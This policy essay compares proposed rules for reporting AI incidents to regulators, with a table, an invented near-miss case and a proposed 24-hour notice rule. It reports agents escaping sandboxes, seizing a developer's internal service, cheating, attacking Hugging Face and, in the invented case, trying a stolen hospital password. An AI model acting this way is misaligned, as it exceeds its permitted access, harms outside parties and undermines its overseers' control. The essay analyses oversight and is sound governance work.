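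Regulators in older industries have more power. Ortega points out that the FAA closed American airspace within about an hour of the first attack on the World Trade Center in 2001. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stationed at least two of its own staff at every nuclear plant. An inspector at OpenAI on 27 June could have asked why the hacking test was still running after the alert. But power alone isn't enough, since the FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX after the first crash and chose not to.

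The Frontier Model Forum argues that a duty to report does not create the ability to respond, and that governments should develop both together. That is true, but it would be a poor reason to postpone reporting until agencies can respond, because an agency that receives no reports will struggle to justify hiring people to read them.

For now, only the developer can stop one of its agents within minutes. An agency can help more with what a single company can't or won't do, such as warning other companies that have the same fault, making sure victims hear about an attack, and checking repairs.

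### Five designs and their costs

The Frontier Model Forum wants mandatory reports only for clearly defined, severe events. Companies would share near misses and other precursors voluntarily. Its main reason is that a company will tell its competitors less about a weakness if doing so also obliges it to tell a regulator. The concern is sensible, and the design keeps the number of official reports low, but it lets companies decide whether to share the most useful warnings. In May 2026, the forum was still exploring how to include governments in its own sharing agreement.

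Arnold and Llerena would instead ask what people outside the company can learn from a report. A developer would report an event if it was unexpected, showed an advanced capability in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or revealed a failure of safety or security. The May incident in which OpenAI's agents reached the internet would have qualified because the sandbox had failed. The "unexpected" criterion is harder to apply, because a developer that has often seen its agents cheat could truthfully say that it expected the next case, even if that case was worse.

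A rule this broad could bring in thousands of reports. Arnold and Llerena would limit the burden by asking only for a simple notice at first, with details after the company has resolved the incident or when officials request them. Companies could combine routine events in anonymised periodic reports, and the agency could drop a type of event from the rules once people understood it well. They also think many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, could have relaxed deadlines. A relaxed deadline may be fine for the full account, but the first notice has to be quick. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face six days after responders discovered that the agents controlled the internal software service.

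Ortega's proposal gives government the most to do. After a developer reported an event that weakened its case for a model's safety, a government agency could coordinate an emergency response, inspect the model and the company's records, and order every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. In his example, an attacker uses a model to write deceptive emails to the staff of an electricity grid. The developer reports this six hours after discovering it, and the agency warns the grid's operators and gives the attacker's details to the police. Twenty days later, the agency begins to investigate why the safeguard failed. Finally, it requires all developers to test their models against similar attacks.

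Of the five designs, only this one would let an agency compel other companies to learn from an incident. The agency would need considerable technical skill, and Ortega leaves open how the government would get it. His design covers only models that the public can use, so the main model in the Hugging Face breach would have been exempt. He also admits that developers would have a reason to claim as little as possible about safety before release, since fewer claims mean fewer reportable events, and suggests that the agency could review the claims. A national security regime may also keep its findings secret from outside researchers, who found several of the 2026 incidents.

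Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding whether to escalate, issue an alert for or discard an incident that might need an international response. Theft of a model's weights or loss of the developer's control would go straight to escalation even without known harm, as would help with a biological weapon. A near miss would lead to an alert if it revealed a fault that might affect other systems or countries. Of their ten test cases, they escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. One alert concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers had needed less than three minutes to get into an exposed database containing 1.5 million access tokens.

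How well the criteria work depends on the information available to whoever applies them. One of the escalated cases was a group of influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors had pieced together the evidence, and Gomez and colleagues think that the campaigns would not have been exposed even if AI developers had shared all their data with each other. They also accept that other assessors might classify some cases differently.

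California already has a law, so it now has to decide how to apply it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the law as trusting companies to manage their own risks while giving officials ways to check. It lists how to sort incident information among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years, and says the state will need to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. One co-author has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which may help with the shortage of expertise.

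The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed even California's light rules, complaining that the law would make developers spend time and resources on "hypothetical risks", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). This objection has some force against the law's requirements for safety plans and risk assessments, but little against an incident report, which needs only four pieces of information about something that has already happened.

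| Design | What happens to a near miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reports of severe events, voluntary sharing of precursors | The developer decides whether to share it | Missed warnings |
| Reports of unexpected events, dangerous capabilities and failed safeguards | The agency gets a short notice | Overload, and disputes over what was unexpected |
| National-security regime | The agency hears within 24 hours if the event weakens the safety case | Secrecy, burden and a need for scarce experts |
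| International escalation criteria | Other countries may get an alert | Dependence on information that nobody may have |
| California's current approach | The developer reports only some cases of deception | Missed warnings, especially if officials read the law narrowly |

### One near miss under two rules

In this invented case, a developer called Alder is testing an agent internally when the agent gets onto the internet and tries to log in to a hospital's computer system with a password it has found. The attempt fails because the hospital cancelled the password a week earlier. Alder discovers the attempt the same day, day 1. A wrong setting in software from an outside testing company let the agent out. A smaller developer, Birch, uses the same software and plans a similar test for day 40.

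Under the Frontier Model Forum's design, Alder has no duty to report because the event caused no harm. Under Arnold and Llerena's, it must send a notice because a safeguard failed. They don't propose a deadline for the notice, so suppose it is 24 hours.

| | Severe events only, with voluntary sharing | Failed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Alder knows that its agent got out. Nobody else does. | Alder tells the agency that its agent got out and tried to enter a hospital's system. Neither knows why. |
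| Day 15 | Alder has found the wrong setting and corrected its own copy. It has told the forum's members, but Birch is not a member. | Alder has told the agency about the setting. The agency has warned the hospital, the testing company and its other customers, including Birch. |
| Day 90 | On day 40, Birch's agent got into another hospital and destroyed records. The agency knows about Birch's incident if the harm was severe enough, but may never hear about Alder's. | Birch corrected the setting before its test. The agency has Alder's full report and has published a summary without names. |

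This example favours the broader rule because Birch is outside the forum. If Birch had been a member and Alder had shared the cause as soon as it knew, Birch could have heard before the agency decided whom to warn. Alder might also have complained to the testing company, as Anthropic did in July, and the company might have corrected the setting for all its customers. But the company would have had some reason not to tell its other customers that it had let one customer's agent escape.

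The broader rule can also fail. Suppose the agency has five analysts and 400 notices waiting when Alder's arrives, and each notice takes one analyst a working day. They would take 80 working days, or 16 weeks, to reach Alder's, and Birch's test would be long over by then. If the analysts first spent 15 minutes sorting each notice, they could get through all 400 in two and a half days, and would probably spot one that mentioned a hospital. How the agency sorts notices can therefore matter as much as what it requires companies to send.

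### A workable rule

Some of these designs would work better together. A developer could have 24 hours from discovery to send a short notice of a few events that its staff can easily recognise:

- an agent acts on an outsider's system without permission
- an agent takes control of one of the developer's own systems or alters its original logs
- a safeguard against help with weapons of mass destruction fails in real use
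- someone steals a model's weights.

Developers would not have to show harm, deception or a cause in the notice. They would report all other cases every three months as counts, grouped by cause, along with the number of runs. Most of the tens of thousands of cases under review would probably belong in those counts, because they never affected an outsider.

The rule would also need to require a named official at the agency to decide by a fixed date what to do about each notice, and to record the reasons even when the decision is to do nothing. Nobody at Babcock & Wilcox had to make such a decision before Three Mile Island. The official should also be able to pause a particular test or training run for a week or so, and the developer could challenge the order quickly in court. Some of these pauses would prove unnecessary, but OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work for longer than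 that in the summer of 2026, so developers should be able to tolerate them.

This rule would help less with the other dangers than with misaligned agents. It would reveal a failed biological safeguard, but not a person using an open-weight model at home. It would hardly affect disinformation, because warnings have to reach editors and social media companies, and an emergency office can do little with them.

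In the Hugging Face case, a notice would have been due on 6 July because the agents had control of the internal software service. That was the day before OpenAI restarted the tests and five days before the attack began. An official who knew little about AI agents might well have accepted OpenAI's assurance that it had closed the weaknesses it knew about. A more knowledgeable official might have asked what would stop the agents from finding another way out, and ordered OpenAI not to restart the tests until it had an answer.
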